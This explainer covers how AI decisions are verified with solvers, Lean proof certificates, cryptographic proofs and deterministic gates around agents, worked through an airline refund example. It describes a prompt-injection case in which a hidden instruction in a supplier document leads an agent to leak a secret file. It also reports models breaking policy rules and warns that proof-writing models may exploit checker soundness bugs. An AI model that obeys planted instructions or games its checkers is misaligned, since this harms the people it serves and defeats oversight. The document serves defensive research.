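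GPT-5.5 also found all 612 without a false alarm, taking 5.9 seconds for each. The solver's advantages here were therefore speed and the kind of evidence it gives. When GPT-5.5 reports that a rule set is safe, an auditor can judge that report only by the model's record on similar cases, whereas a solver result of "unsatisfiable" covers every input to that rule set.

The benchmark's rule sets are synthetic and small. The team established the right answers for the simplest kind by trying every possible input, which also proves those answers correct. R3 could be checked the same way, since 365 possible days, with or without a cancellation, make only 730 cases. Solvers become necessary when there are too many combinations to try.

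The team also encoded three published medical guidelines and planted a realistic mistake in a copy of each. One guideline requires urgent treatment in pregnancy if *either* of two blood pressure readings is very high. The faulty copy required both, and the solver found a hypothetical case in which a patient with only one high reading would go untreated.

The checking program reported solver timeouts as "the property holds" until a comparison with the known answers exposed the error. So the trusted base includes the code around the solver as well as the solver.

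### What the AWS product leaves to the pipeline

AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* lists several limits:

- The checks run in "detect mode only". They return findings, and the customer's own software has to decide whether to send, rewrite or withhold the answer.
- They need the complete response, so the assistant can't show its text as it writes.
- They don't protect against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to the model in its input.
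- They support only US English, and a source document can have at most 50,000 characters. Longer documents have to go in as sections.
- Exponents and other non-linear arithmetic may cause a timeout.

A separate AWS service, Greenlight, blocks agents' tool calls that violate a company's rules (Pogorelec, 2026, *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules*). It was still in preview in December 2026, according to *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance* (Millward, 2026).

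A "valid" result covers only the claims that the models translated. If an answer makes several claims, the overall result is the worst individual one, but AWS's ranking of results doesn't include untranslated text. A pipeline that uses only the overall result could therefore approve an answer that the system checked only in part.

A solver's findings are easier to audit than a model judge's because each one includes the translation and the rules that justify it. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025), the first version of the AWS paper, points out that a third party could rederive the result with a theorem prover. The auditor would still have to trust that prover, unless it also produced a proof that a small program could recheck. Someone would also have to read the translation to confirm that it matches what the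 customer and the assistant wrote.

### Where R3 can still go wrong

R3 has only one exception, but a model could mistranslate it in at least two ways. It might split R3 into two rules, "after 30 days, no refund" and "if the airline cancelled, refund". Each looks right on its own, but in the test case both apply and contradict each other, so the system returns "impossible" for a refund that R3 permits. An and colleagues found this error in the airline policy they vetted, where one rule denied refunds to passengers who didn't travel on a flight that operated and another granted them to passengers who were denied boarding.

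The model might instead translate R3 literally, as only a prohibition that says "if more than 30 days have passed and the airline did not cancel, the refund is not permitted". This version never establishes that any refund *is* permitted, so the solver would classify "you can get a refund" as "satisfiable", not "valid", even for a customer who paid yesterday. The earlier encoding avoids this by defining exactly when R3 permits a refund. Its variable has to mean "permitted by R3" because a refund that passes R3 can still fail another rule, as the proposed $420 refund fails R2.

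The translation of the answer can fail too. Suppose a customer writes "my flight was cancelled" after cancelling the booking themselves. All three models could set `cancelled` to true, and this wrong reading would get a confidence score of 1 because the score measures only agreement. A careful description of the variable helps, such as "true only if the airline cancelled the flight". AWS considers such descriptions the most important factor in accurate translation. As another safeguard, *Instantiation-Based Formalization of Logical Reasoning Tasks Using Language Models and Logical Solvers* has the model also write concrete examples and uses a solver to check the translation against them. For R3, one example might be that a customer who paid ten days ago can get a refund.

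Finally, the customer may be wrong or lying about the cancellation. The system can then return "valid" for a refund that R3 forbids, even when the rules, the translation and the logic are all correct. AWS gives a similar example of a student with a fake doctor's note. The pipeline should therefore take the payment date and the cancellation flag from the airline's records.

Once it does that, ordinary code can check R3 by evaluating `days <= 30 or cancelled` almost instantly, without a language model or a solver and with a much smaller trusted base. The solver is more useful for checking the message to the customer. If the policy has a rule against claiming bereavement fares after travel, the solver should return "invalid" for a message like the one in the Air Canada case. A promise of a free upgrade might not match any variable in the policy, so the airline should withhold any message that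 contains an untranslated claim.

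## Attaching a proof or certificate that a small program can check

A formal proof can be hard to find but is easy to check, like the factors of 8,051 in the earlier example. Any program can therefore be used to find one, including a language model that is usually wrong.

Even with a sound checker, the model may seldom produce anything that passes. *GenOS* (Priami, 2026) bounds this risk for systems that generate code and retry after a rejection. If each attempt succeeds with probability at least p, even after all earlier attempts have failed, the chance of no success in n attempts is at most (1 − p)^n. For five attempts with p = 0.3, that is 17%. A model's average success rate can't be used as p, because the model may solve most tasks on the first attempt and never solve a few others.

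A proof is worth attaching only if checking it is easier than checking the claim directly. For R1 it isn't, because comparing $420 with the ticket price is as quick as checking any proof. Proofs are useful for claims about many cases at once, such as "no sequence of requests can take a customer past $500 in a day", and for readers who can't see the data.

### Proof-carrying code

George Necula introduced the idea for software in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997). Computers often run programs from untrusted sources, such as operating system extensions. In Necula's scheme, the computer's owner sets a safety policy, such as "the program accesses only its own memory", and the supplier sends the program with a proof that it complies. Before the first run, the owner's computer uses the program and the policy to derive the exact formula that must be proved, then checks that the supplier's proof establishes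 it. If someone alters the program in transit, the formula normally changes and the proof fails. If the proof still passes, the altered program also complies with the policy.

Ma, Lai and colleagues (2025) note in *PRISM* that most industrial code generators still produce no machine-checkable evidence of correctness. Their system uses a language model to generate documents for car software and cross-border legal jurisdiction, and attaches such evidence to each document.

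### What the kernel checks

Koomullil's proof language, Lean 4, is also a programming language, so one file can hold both a program and a proof about it. Here is R2's counter with a proof that it respects the cap:

```
def step (spent amount : Nat) : Nat :=
  if spent + amount ≤ 500 then spent + amount else spent

theorem cap (spent amount : Nat) (h : spent ≤ 500) :
    step spent amount ≤ 500 := by
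  unfold step
  split <;> omega
```

The function `step` computes the day's total after one proposal. `Nat` is the type of whole numbers from zero up, so refunds can't be negative. The theorem is that a total of at most 500 stays at most 500 after any proposal. Each day starts at zero, so applying the theorem once per proposal covers every sequence of requests.

The last two lines tell Lean's automation to treat the two cases of the `if` separately and do the arithmetic. The automation produces a proof term, a complete record of the argument in a small formal language. The kernel, a small program at the core of Lean, checks the term. A fault in the automation can therefore make a proof fail, but it can't make a false theorem pass. *Lean: Machine-Checked Mathematics and Verified Programming*, a presentation about the language, gives a minimal example. To prove that 3 is odd, one supplies a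 number k with 3 = 2k + 1. The kernel accepts k = 1 and rejects k = 2.

Lean's kernel can accept a theorem that hasn't been fully proved. An author can write `sorry` in place of an unfinished part, and Lean accepts the theorem with a warning. An author can also add axioms, which Lean accepts without proof, and one of them could be the claim itself. Lean's command `#print axioms` lists every axiom a theorem depends on, including the one `sorry` uses. Koomullil counts a certificate as valid only if the kernel accepts it and this list contains nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms and the assumptions the certificate declares.

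Neither check covers what the statement means. Rute (2025), in *A better Lean checker*, shows that Lean accepts "1 + 0 = 0" after one line redefines `+` as multiplication. The build, an external checker and the axiom list all look normal, because 1 × 0 is 0. If the same line appeared above the code for R2, the day's total would start at 0 and stay there, since 0 × 420 is 0. The counter would then allow every refund, even though the theorem about the cap would still be true.

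Models now write long machine-checked proofs, so stating the right theorem has become the harder part. Whoever relies on the theorem should write, or at least read, its definitions and statement, and leave only the proof to the model.

### Bugs in the checkers themselves

Lean's kernel has had soundness bugs, and people using AI found several of them in 2026. In July, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about whole numbers, with no `sorry`. Kumar had produced it with AI assistance, and it exploited the kernel's handling of certain nested data types, according to the developers' account quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The developers released a fix an hour after receiving a bug report with a minimal example. According to the release notes for Lean 4.32.2 (2026), the bug could make the kernel accept any theorem,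 even in the recommended set-up for checking untrusted proofs.

Six days earlier, the developers had fixed a milder bug, which Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the notes for Lean 4.32.1 (2026), an attacker could exploit it only by running malicious code in the same process as the kernel. In September, Lean 4.34.0 (2026) removed three more ways to prove a false statement. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had reported all three, using the company's internal models.

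The code around the kernel can also fail. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a nonsensical proof that Lean marked as correct in versions up to 4.33.1. The fault was outside the kernel, in a function for cutting up strings.

One defence is to run a second checker. Independent programmers have written several other kernels, including nanoda, which is written in Rust. Lean (2026) runs a public site for them, since a disagreement between two kernels can expose a bug that neither would reveal alone. But two kernels can accept the same bogus proof. Nanoda didn't have Kumar's bug, yet it accepted one of the bogus proofs from September. Kumar also showed that a single proof could exploit both the July bug in Lean and an unrelated bug in nanoda.

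The September exploits all need a deliberately constructed input, so they hardly matter to mathematicians checking their own work. The risk is greater in a decision pipeline, where a model writes the proofs. A model that tries anything the checker might accept could find such a flaw without anybody intending it. An operator should therefore check proofs in a separate process. That may not be enough, because some of the bugs persist there unless an external checker also runs, according to another set of Lean release notes. Rechecking stored certificates after each fix also makes sense. Koomullil's code, from May 2026, uses a version of Lean that predates all of these fixes.

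### Drawing a boundary around the model

Koomullil's framework produces certificates for individual answers and actions. It divides the pipeline at a trust boundary. The language model and everything else that judges language are below the boundary, while computations that Lean can check, such as adding up weights or comparing a file's age with a limit, are above it. Each certificate lists the judgements it takes from below the boundary as assumptions.

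The published code contains 46 checked declarations, of which 17 use no axioms at all. The rest use Lean's standard axioms, named assumptions or both. Five of the assumptions are permanent:

- a paraphrase keeps the meaning of the original;
- a model correctly judges whether a passage supports or contradicts a claim;
- a list of separate claims faithfully represents an answer;
- the stated confidence in a reasoning step is justified;
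- repeated samples from a model are independent.

Koomullil specifies what evidence an operator should keep for each one. For the judgement about support, the evidence is a comparison with expert labels, repeated every month and after any change to the model or the documents.

Producing a certificate takes much more computation than rechecking it, because the pipeline may have to compare every claim with every retrieved passage. Koomullil roughly estimates, without measurements, that in the heaviest configurations producing one takes 5 to 20 times as much computation as generating the plain answer.

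### Claims that the evidence contradicts

The grounding certificate is for answers based on retrieved documents. One model splits the answer into claims and gives each a weight. Another scores how strongly the documents support each claim and how strongly they contradict it. Thresholds on the two scores give four classes:

| | Weak contradiction | Strong contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong support** | Supported | Contested |
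| **Weak support** | Unknown | Contradicted |

The pipeline sends the answer only if supported claims make up enough of the total weight and contested and contradicted claims make up little of it. The Lean proof that the gate follows this rule follows almost directly from the gate's definition. The proof does not cover the hard part, which is deciding whether a document contradicts a claim.

If an answer fails, the pipeline can send the part with the greatest total weight that satisfies every constraint. One of Koomullil's examples is a clinical answer with five claims. The documents contradict the claim that an allergy check was clear and don't confirm or refute the follow-up schedule, so the pipeline drops both. Another constraint forbids recommending the drug without a clear allergy check, so the pipeline drops the recommendation too. This leaves the diagnosis and the dose frequency for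 a drug that the answer no longer names. The result still satisfies every constraint because none of them ties the dose to the drug.

Koomullil tested the certificate on HotpotQA, a collection of questions that require facts from several passages. GPT-5 changed a claim in each of 264 answers so that the passages contradicted it, and another 203 answers stayed unchanged.

| Method | Contradictions caught | False blocks |
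|---|---|---|
| Certificate, at least 50% of weight supported | 100% | 6.4% |
| Certificate, at least 90% of weight supported | 100% | 22.7% |
| Contradiction scores alone | 97.7% | 4.4% |
| Text similarity, at a threshold that catches all | 100% | 26.6% |

The certificate clearly beat text similarity, but its advantage over the contradiction scores alone was small. It caught 6 more altered answers than those scores did, but also blocked 4 more good ones.

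The perfect catch rate probably overstates what an operator would see, because GPT-5 wrote the contradictions, was one of the three models that chose which to keep, and then served as the contradiction checker. The 6.4% false-block rate also depends on picking the most favourable threshold, which the hypothesis allowed, and Koomullil had rewritten three of the six hypotheses after earlier runs. How the checker read passages, a choice made below the boundary, mattered even more than the threshold. When it read them one at a time instead of together, false blocks rose from 6.4% to 35%, because no single passage supported a claim that drew on two.

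### Stability under rewording

A pipeline usually searches documents by turning the query into an embedding, a list of numbers that is close to the lists for texts with similar meanings. Two customers who ask the same question in different words should get the same documents.

Koomullil's stability certificate starts from two lists of edits to a query, one of rewordings that keep its meaning and one of edits that change it. R_inv is the largest distance that any listed rewording moves the query's embedding, and R_sig is the smallest distance that any listed meaning-changing edit moves it. The stability condition is R_sig > R_inv, so every listed meaning-changing edit must move the embedding further than any listed rewording does.

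For 209 short questions, the condition held in 30% of cases with an OpenAI embedding model and in 20% with an open one. The targets were 80% and 60%. For 64 passages of about 110 tokens, it held in 100% and 98%. Koomullil attributes the low rates for short questions to embeddings of short texts mostly reflecting the wording. Adding "not" changes one word, while a free paraphrase may change nearly all of them. This is a problem for the refund assistant because "the airline cancelled my flight" and "I cancelled my flight" have very similar wording but opposite outcomes under R3.

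A separate theorem holds whether or not the condition does. If u and v are the embeddings of the query and a listed rewording, and d is the embedding of a document, scaled to length 1, then by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality:

|u·d − v·d| ≤ |u − v| × |d| ≤ R_inv

The rewording can therefore change the document's similarity score by at most R_inv. The bound is correct but too loose to be very useful. Even for the long passages, 63% to 73% of rewordings changed the set of ten best matches, and the bound predicted poorly which ones would.

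### Actions with preconditions

Certificates for actions give each tool a precondition and a postcondition. For example, deleting a file might require that the file belongs to the user, is in the agent's folder and is more than 30 days old. Lean checks the precondition, a trusted program carries out the action, and Lean checks the postcondition on the result. Each step must begin in the state where the previous one ended. The proofs use no axioms, but the preconditions could still be wrong.

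Koomullil planned to provoke unsafe actions by planting instructions in what the agent read, but GPT-5 refused more than 95% of them. Koomullil therefore inserted 18 unsafe file operations directly into the agent's runs. The certificate gate blocked 12 of them (67%), short of the 95% target, while a deny-list of forbidden patterns blocked 5 (28%). The gate blocked none of six legitimate destructive actions, but with so few cases the true rate of false blocks could be as high as 46%.

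The gate missed the target because of its rules rather than its proofs. Five of the six operations that got through were deletions within the limit of five, and the gate blocked the next deletion. Similarly, R2 would let a fraudster collect five refunds of $100 and stop the sixth. The remaining operation moved a recently changed file, and the age rule covered deletions but not moves. If the five permitted deletions don't count as attacks, the gate blocked 12 of 13 attacks (92%), still below the target.

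### A stability budget for the whole pipeline

Small disturbances can grow as they pass through a pipeline. Koomullil gives each stage a margin m, the limit below which a disturbance can't change the stage's decision, and a gain g, the most by which the stage can multiply a disturbance. The pipeline's budget is the smallest value, over all stages i, of:

m_i / (g_1 × g_2 × … × g_(i−1))

Suppose three stages have margins of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, and the first two have gains of 2 and 1.5:

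| Stage | Margin | Growth before this stage | Input disturbance it can take |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 2 | 0.4 / 2 = 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 2 × 1.5 = 3 | 0.5 / 3 ≈ 0.17 |

The budget is about 0.17. A disturbance of 0.16 reaches the third stage as at most 0.48, which is within its margin. A disturbance of 0.18 could reach it as 0.54, so the guarantee no longer applies, although the decision may well stay the same. The third stage sets the limit despite having the largest margin, because the disturbance can triple by then. If a stage makes a yes-or-no decision, a disturbance within its margin doesn't change its output, so its gain is zero and the later stages don't restrict the budget.

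These are distances between embeddings, so nobody can tell from 0.17 which rewordings are safe. An operator can measure the distance for each rewording on a list, but the list won't contain everything customers write.

Priami's budget for rewordings measures how far a rewording shifts the probabilities of the possible outcomes, and it adds the effects of each stage instead of multiplying them. If the first shift is at most 0.05 and two later stages contribute at most 0.01 and 0.02, the probability of any final outcome changes by at most 0.08. The effects add because processing can't increase the difference between two probability distributions, although it can increase the distance between two embeddings.

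Lean has checked Koomullil's stability theorem only for two stages. The version for any number of stages, which the three-stage example needs, has been specified precisely but not compiled. The same is true of the budget formula and the earlier proposition that a sampler alone can't guarantee a valid output. The "Universal Assurance Card" is also only a specification. It would record a verdict for each answer, such as "certified" or "abstain", and the measurements behind it. Koomullil's example cards contain made-up numbers.

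### Certificates for controllers

Physical control suits proofs better because equations describe how the system moves. An engineer may want to show that a machine starting in one region never enters another, however long it runs. A barrier certificate can show this for every starting point, which simulation can't. The certificate is a function W of the machine's state that is at least zero at every permitted start, negative at every unsafe state, and increasing over time wherever it equals zero. The machine can't reach an unsafe state because W would have to fall through zero, where it always increases.

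*LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to propose the function and, where needed, the control policy. In the paper's running example, the state is a pair of numbers (x, y). The machine starts within 0.6 of the origin and must stay out of a disc of radius 1 around (2, 2). The controls u and v must stay between −1 and 1.

```
x' = y + u
y' = −0.3x − 0.2(1 + cos x)y − 0.1x³ + v

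proposed controls:     u = −x/(1 + x²),  v = −y/(1 + y²)
proposed certificate:  W = 1 − x² − y²
```

Solvers quickly confirmed that the controls stay within their limits and that W has the right sign in both regions. The last condition, that W increases on the circle x² + y² = 1, contains a cosine. Only one of the four solvers could handle it in this form, and it timed out after 30 seconds. A model then wrote a Lean proof, which the kernel accepted on the third attempt. The proof splits the rate of change of W into three parts:

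- 2x²/(1 + x²) + 2y²/(1 + y²) is at least x² + y², which is 1 on the circle;
- (x²/5 − 7/5)xy is at least −0.7;
- 0.4(1 + cos x)y² is at least 0.

The rate is therefore at least 0.3 everywhere on the circle.

The full system found and verified certificates for 81 of 105 test systems, compared with 57 using solvers alone and 60 using Lean alone. Cao and colleagues also timed each method on the 81 successful certificates. Solvers took an average of 2 to 8 seconds for the systems they could verify, while Lean took 9 to 11 minutes, mostly because a model had to find the proofs. Engineers can accept these times because they do this work once, before the controller runs, but the wait would be too long for a customer expecting a refund.

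The model can write only the proof, not the definitions or the theorem, which rules out tricks like the redefined plus sign. The system also rejects `sorry` and additional axioms. But the 81 certificates depend on 296 separate conditions, and the only evidence for 253 of those conditions is that a solver returned "unsatisfiable". The trusted base therefore still includes the solvers, as well as the equations, which a worn motor may not follow.

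### Proving compliance without showing the data

An airline can show a regulator that a refund followed the rules by opening its records, but these contain private information. A digital signature proves who sent a message, but not that an action was allowed. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (Gabbay, 2026) proposes attaching a cryptographic proof that the action satisfies a formal rule.

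Gabbay first translates the rule into arithmetic, with 0 for true and any positive number for false:

- "A equals B" becomes (A − B)², which is zero only if they are equal.
- "P and Q" becomes a sum, which is zero only if both parts are.
- "P or Q" becomes a product, which is zero if either part is.
- A limit such as "at most 30" becomes 0 if it holds and 1 if it doesn't.

For the proposed $420 refund, with the cancellation flag set to 1, this gives:

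| Rule | Condition | Value |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | 420 ≤ 420 | 0 |
| R2 | 130 + 420 ≤ 500 | 1 |
| R3 | 32 ≤ 30 or flag = 1 | 1 × (1 − 1)² = 0 |
| All three | R1 and R2 and R3 | 0 + 1 + 0 = 1 |

The total isn't zero, so the airline can't produce a valid proof unless it breaks the cryptography or gets extraordinarily lucky. If the refund were $370, the total would be zero and the airline could send a short proof of this. In a zero-knowledge version, the regulator would learn that the refund followed the rules without learning the price, the date or the customer's name.

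The airline also has to commit to its records in advance, for example by publishing a digital fingerprint of them. Otherwise it could invent a cancelled flight and prove that the refund complied with R3. Gabbay outlines the method and leaves a full implementation for later.

### Proving that a particular model ran

Cryptography can also prove that an output came from a particular model. A provider might charge for a large model and secretly run a cheaper one. To rule this out, the provider commits to the model's weights and proves that running them on the input produces the output. If the model samples at random, the proof must also cover the random numbers.

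Such a proof must cover much more computation than a proof about a rule. Checking R1 to R3 takes a handful of comparisons. A model with 8 billion parameters performs roughly 16 billion arithmetic operations per token, or about 800 billion for a 50-token refund record, not counting those needed to process the customer's request.

Koomullil describes a lighter alternative in which the provider commits to the random seed, the starting state and each generated token. An auditor can later check the run against these commitments. The check assumes that the same inputs always give the same tokens, which rounding in parallel hardware can prevent.

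Neither proof can replace the other. The airline's payment program requires proof that a refund obeys the rules, and that proof is equally good whether a model or a clerk chose the amount. A hospital whose regulator has approved one specific model needs proof that this model produced the recommendation. If the airline proved that its approved model had proposed the $420 refund, the proof would be valid, but the refund would still break R2.

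## Allowing, blocking or changing a proposed decision before it takes effect

Whatever proof or certificate comes with the $420 refund, the gate still has to decide whether the airline pays it. Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, divide the work into proposing, deciding and executing. For the refund assistant, the procedure would be:

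1. The model picks an action from a fixed list, such as `refund`, and fills in its typed fields. It can't call the payment program itself.
2. The gate looks up the current facts in the airline's own systems: the price, the payment date, the cancellation flag and today's refunds.
3. A deterministic program, with no language model inside it, evaluates the rules on the proposal and these facts.
4. If every rule passes, a trusted program turns the proposal into a payment. Otherwise no money moves, and the model receives the reason.

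The deciding program has to be outside the model because a model reads the airline's instructions, the customer's message and any attached document as one stream of tokens, so a document can contain text that imitates an instruction. Bhattarai and Vu argue that training can make a model less likely to obey such text but can't rule it out, since nothing in the tokens proves who wrote them. They compare this with databases that executed commands attackers typed into web forms. The lasting fix there was to send commands and data through separate channels rather than to detect suspicious text better.

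### The authorisation theorem

Let A be the list of action types, and let σ be the function that returns "allow" or "deny" for an action, its parameters and the context. The theorem that Bhattarai and Vu give is:

*If σ is correctly implemented, is deterministic, contains no language model and decides on every action before it runs, then no sequence of model outputs can cause an action outside A to run, or an action for which σ returns "deny".*

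The proof is almost immediate, because an action that ran must have passed σ. The theorem adds little to its assumptions, but an auditor can use it to identify which components to check. This trusted base contains the parser that reads the proposal, the program that evaluates the rules, the records it uses, and the program that makes the payment.

The guarantee covers only authorisation, and Bhattarai and Vu say explicitly that an authorised action can still do harm. R1 to R3 limit refunds, but none of them requires that a refund be owed. A customer who paid ten days ago and has since taken the flight could get a full refund without breaking any of the three.

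Manipulated text can't change σ but can change what the model writes in the fields. If the model enters another customer's number, the gate looks up that customer's ticket and may correctly find that a refund is allowed. The airline should therefore take the customer's identity from the login, not from the proposal. Like any soundness result, the theorem also holds for a gate that denies everything.

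### Conditions for a working gate

Every path to the payment program has to go through the gate. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes FORGE, a monitor that intercepts an agent's tool calls and its requests through common web libraries. Code that opens a network connection another way bypasses it. A simple safeguard is to give only the gate the payment program's password, so that other routes don't work. Similarly, FORGE can withhold the credentials for a web request until it has approved the request.

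The model must also be unable to alter the facts the gate uses. In one of the simulated airline tasks that Reddy and colleagues ran, the customer gives false information to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. Agents without a gate handled this task correctly in at most 1 of 16 runs. With a gate that read the booking from the database, they succeeded in all 16.

If a fact is missing, the gate should refuse. The gates in that experiment do the opposite: if a gate crashes, the call goes through. This avoids extra false blocks in a study of task success, but it would be a poor choice for payments. The wording of a rule can have the same effect without any crash. FORGE treats a fact that nobody has supplied as false, so these two versions of R3 behave differently when the payment date is missing:

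```
deny  if days > 30 and not cancelled
allow if days <= 30 or cancelled
```

If the airline didn't cancel the flight, the first version doesn't deny the refund, because the gate can't establish that more than 30 days have passed. Under the second version, the gate can't establish that the refund is permitted, so it applies its default decision, which should be "deny". An airline that writes its limits as permissions and refuses by default is safe against most gaps in its data.

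Finally, the facts must not change between the check and the payment. In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) assume for their system, Agent-C, that no other process modifies the data that the tools use, but a busy airline can't assume this. To handle the two simultaneous $300 refunds from earlier, the gate has to check the day's total and add the new refund to it in one indivisible step, such as a database transaction, before the money goes out. The payment program must then pay exactly the refund that the gate approved, and only once, even if a network error makes it retry.

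### Resolving the refund case

For the test case, the gate's work looks like this:

```
proposal   refund, customer C1042, $420, "Flight cancelled"
records    price $420, paid 32 days ago, cancelled by airline,
           $130 refunded today

R1         420 <= 420                        pass
R3         32 <= 30 or cancelled by airline  pass
R2         130 + 420 = 550 <= 500            fail

decision   deny; $370 left under today's cap
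```

R4 needs a separate check of the message, unless the model chose it from an approved list. The result is the same either way, because one failed rule is enough to stop the payment. The airline then has three options:

| Response | What the customer gets today | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Block | Nothing more | R3 permits a refund, and the customer has to ask again |
| Offer $370 | Up to $370 | May be the wrong amount |
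| Escalate | Whatever an employee decides | The customer waits, and the employee's time costs money |

Whether $370 is the right compromise depends on what the earlier $130 was for. If it was a partial refund of the same ticket, the airline owes only $290, and paying $370 would bring the total to $500 on a $420 ticket. This overpayment would satisfy R1 to R3, which is the gap in the rules noted earlier. If the $130 was for something else, $370 is the correct amount for today, and the airline can pay the remaining $50 tomorrow.

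A gate should change an amount only if the rules determine the new one. Suppose the airline adds the rule suggested earlier, that the total refunded on a ticket may not exceed its price. The program can then set the refund to the smaller of what is left of the ticket price and what is left of today's cap, which gives $290 in the first situation and $370 in the second. The message has to change too, since promising the full $420 would now be false. The changed refund is a new proposal, so the gate should check it against all the rules again.

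Without the extra rule, the best outcome is to deny the $420 and send the case and its figures to an employee. The employee still needs explicit authority to exceed the $500 cap, and the gate should record that authority as one of its facts.

### Rules about an action, an order or an origin

Gates differ in what their rules can refer to. The table shows the typical form of a rule in each of three systems, with examples for the airline.

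| System | Typical rule | Airline example |
|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | If this action comes up and this condition holds, respond in this way | If a refund comes up and exceeds $500, block it |
| Agent-C | This action only after that one | No refund until the assistant has confirmed who the customer is |
| FORGE | No action that depends on this kind of data | No refund to a bank account whose number came from an attachment |

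*Sovereign Agentic Loops* (He and Yu, 2026) describes AgentSpec as a rule language in which each rule has a trigger, a condition and an enforcement step. According to Kamath and colleagues, AgentSpec's rules can't refer to the data behind the tools, which R2 would need for the ledger.

Agent-C keeps a record of all tool calls so far, with their inputs and outputs. When the model writes a new call, the system adds it to the record and uses a solver to check whether the rules can still hold. If they can't, or if the solver reaches no answer, the system discards the call. With an open model, it goes back to the start of the rejected call and lets the model continue from there. Commercial providers don't expose the necessary probabilities, so the system has to resend the whole prompt to their models. When Kamath and colleagues tested both methods on the same small model and retail tasks, resending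 the prompt raised output from 359 to 600 tokens per call to the agent and lowered task success from 42.1% to 36.5%.

One of their test cases concerns a refund. A customer paid by credit card and wants the money sent to a PayPal account. The shop's policy allows refunds only to the original payment method or an existing gift card. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had this policy in its instructions and still tried to send the money to PayPal. The Agent-C rule is:

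```
payment_method_same(order_id, payment) == true
    or contains(payment, "gift_card")
```

With this rule in place, the agent refused and passed the case to a human employee. The rule is looser than the policy, though, because it accepts any payment method whose name contains "gift_card", so another program has to check that the card belongs to the customer.

Agent-C also accepts rules that require a later action, such as closing a file after opening it. As with the airline's payment confirmations, no gate can make that action happen. If the agent stops too early, the system can only record that the session ended in error.

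FORGE's rules are about where data came from. Its authors give the example of an agent that has to summarise a supplier's document and email the summary. The document contains a hidden instruction to send internal data to an outsider. The agent reads the document, then a confidential file, and then tries to send an email. Each step could be legitimate on its own. FORGE records every message, tool call and result, and links each one to the earlier ones that may have influenced it. The rule is in Datalog, a simple logic language for databases:

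```
Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
```

The rule denies any action *a* that sends something outside and depends on both untrusted input and secret data. Two further rules pass the labels "tainted" and "secret" along the dependency links, however long the chain is. FORGE can't observe which parts of the input a model used, so it assumes that each model message depends on everything in the conversation. This avoids missed dependencies but can block actions that should be allowed.

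Palumbo and colleagues tested the supplier example on GPT-4.1-mini. With only a prompt telling it not to leak data, the agent sent the secret file in all five runs. With FORGE, it sent the file in none of five runs, and it still completed a harmless version of the task every time.

Kamath and colleagues compared several guards on simulated retail service. One of them, DynaGuard, is a language model that judges whether each action follows the written policy. The results below are for the open model Qwen3-32B.

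| Guard | Followed all the rules | Followed them and completed the task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 25.5% |
| DynaGuard | 77.1% | 9.6% |
| AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% |
| Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% |

The 100% is expected, because Agent-C enforces the policy that the test measures. The second column is more informative, because a guard could follow every rule by stopping all work. An exception to Agent-C's lead is the airline tasks, where AgentSpec completed slightly more with the same model (38.7% compared with 35.8%). The Agent-C team also wrote the rules used to test AgentSpec, so a specialist in AgentSpec's language might get better results from it.

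Stronger models need the gate less often but still benefit from it. Without a gate, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the retail rules in 93% of ordinary tasks, but it completed the harmful action in 5 of the 17 tasks where a customer tried to get something forbidden. With Agent-C as the gate, it completed the harmful action in none of those 17 tasks.

### The time a decision takes

Evaluating written rules takes very little time. Palumbo and colleagues ran 32 agents at once on simulated airline tasks and measured a median time per decision of 0.19 milliseconds at the FORGE server and 0.72 milliseconds at the agent.

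He and Yu report a median time of 12.4 milliseconds for their gate, which controls changes to cloud computers. They also cite a median of 53 milliseconds for Open Agent Passport, a specification for gates that check each tool call against written policies and sign a record of the decision. Bhattarai and Vu's figure of "less than 50ms" is a target for future systems rather than a measurement. In He and Yu's benchmark, written policies stopped 93% of the unsafe proposals, and the other 7% failed a check that compares the proposal with the model's explanation for it. This second check is less reliable because a misled model can give a consistent explanation for a harmful action.

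These figures come from different rules and set-ups, so they don't show which design is fastest. For a refund, all of these delays are negligible compared with the seconds a model needs to write its proposal, but they would matter in high-frequency trading.

The larger delay comes from the extra work the model does after a rejection. With Agent-C, average task time for Qwen3-32B rose 44%, from 333 seconds without a guard to 480 seconds. FORGE increased typical task time on customer-service tasks by less than 7%.

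### Checking a recommendation as an action

How often a gate has to intervene depends on how often models propose something the rules forbid. *Auditing AI Investment Recommendations as Executable Actions* (Barbieri, Vargas and Ferraz, 2026) examines this for investment advice, checking only whether a broker could carry out the advice under the stated rules, not whether it would make money.

In the main set-up, the broker charges $2.50 for each $1,000 of an order, or part of $1,000. The fee is $2.50 for one $900 order and $5 in total for two $450 orders. The rules forbid splitting an order if this raises the total fee. They also forbid orders below $250, because the fee would exceed 1%.

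GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each received 24 deliberately difficult scenarios, three times under each of three prompts. The table gives the share of runs that broke no rule.

| Prompt | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Task only | 60% | 53% |
| Rules stated in words | 58% | 57% |
| Fee arithmetic already worked out | 100% | 99% |

Under the first prompt, GPT-5.5 failed only on arithmetic. It proposed 29 splits that raised the fee and 18 orders that were too small, sometimes in the same run. Opus 4.8 mostly failed by giving no amounts, which it did in 30 of its 72 runs. The paper's summary, that both models fail on arithmetic and not on judgement, fits GPT-5.5 better than Opus 4.8. But supplying the arithmetic fixed nearly all of both models' failures. Neither model had access to tools, and a calculator might have helped too.

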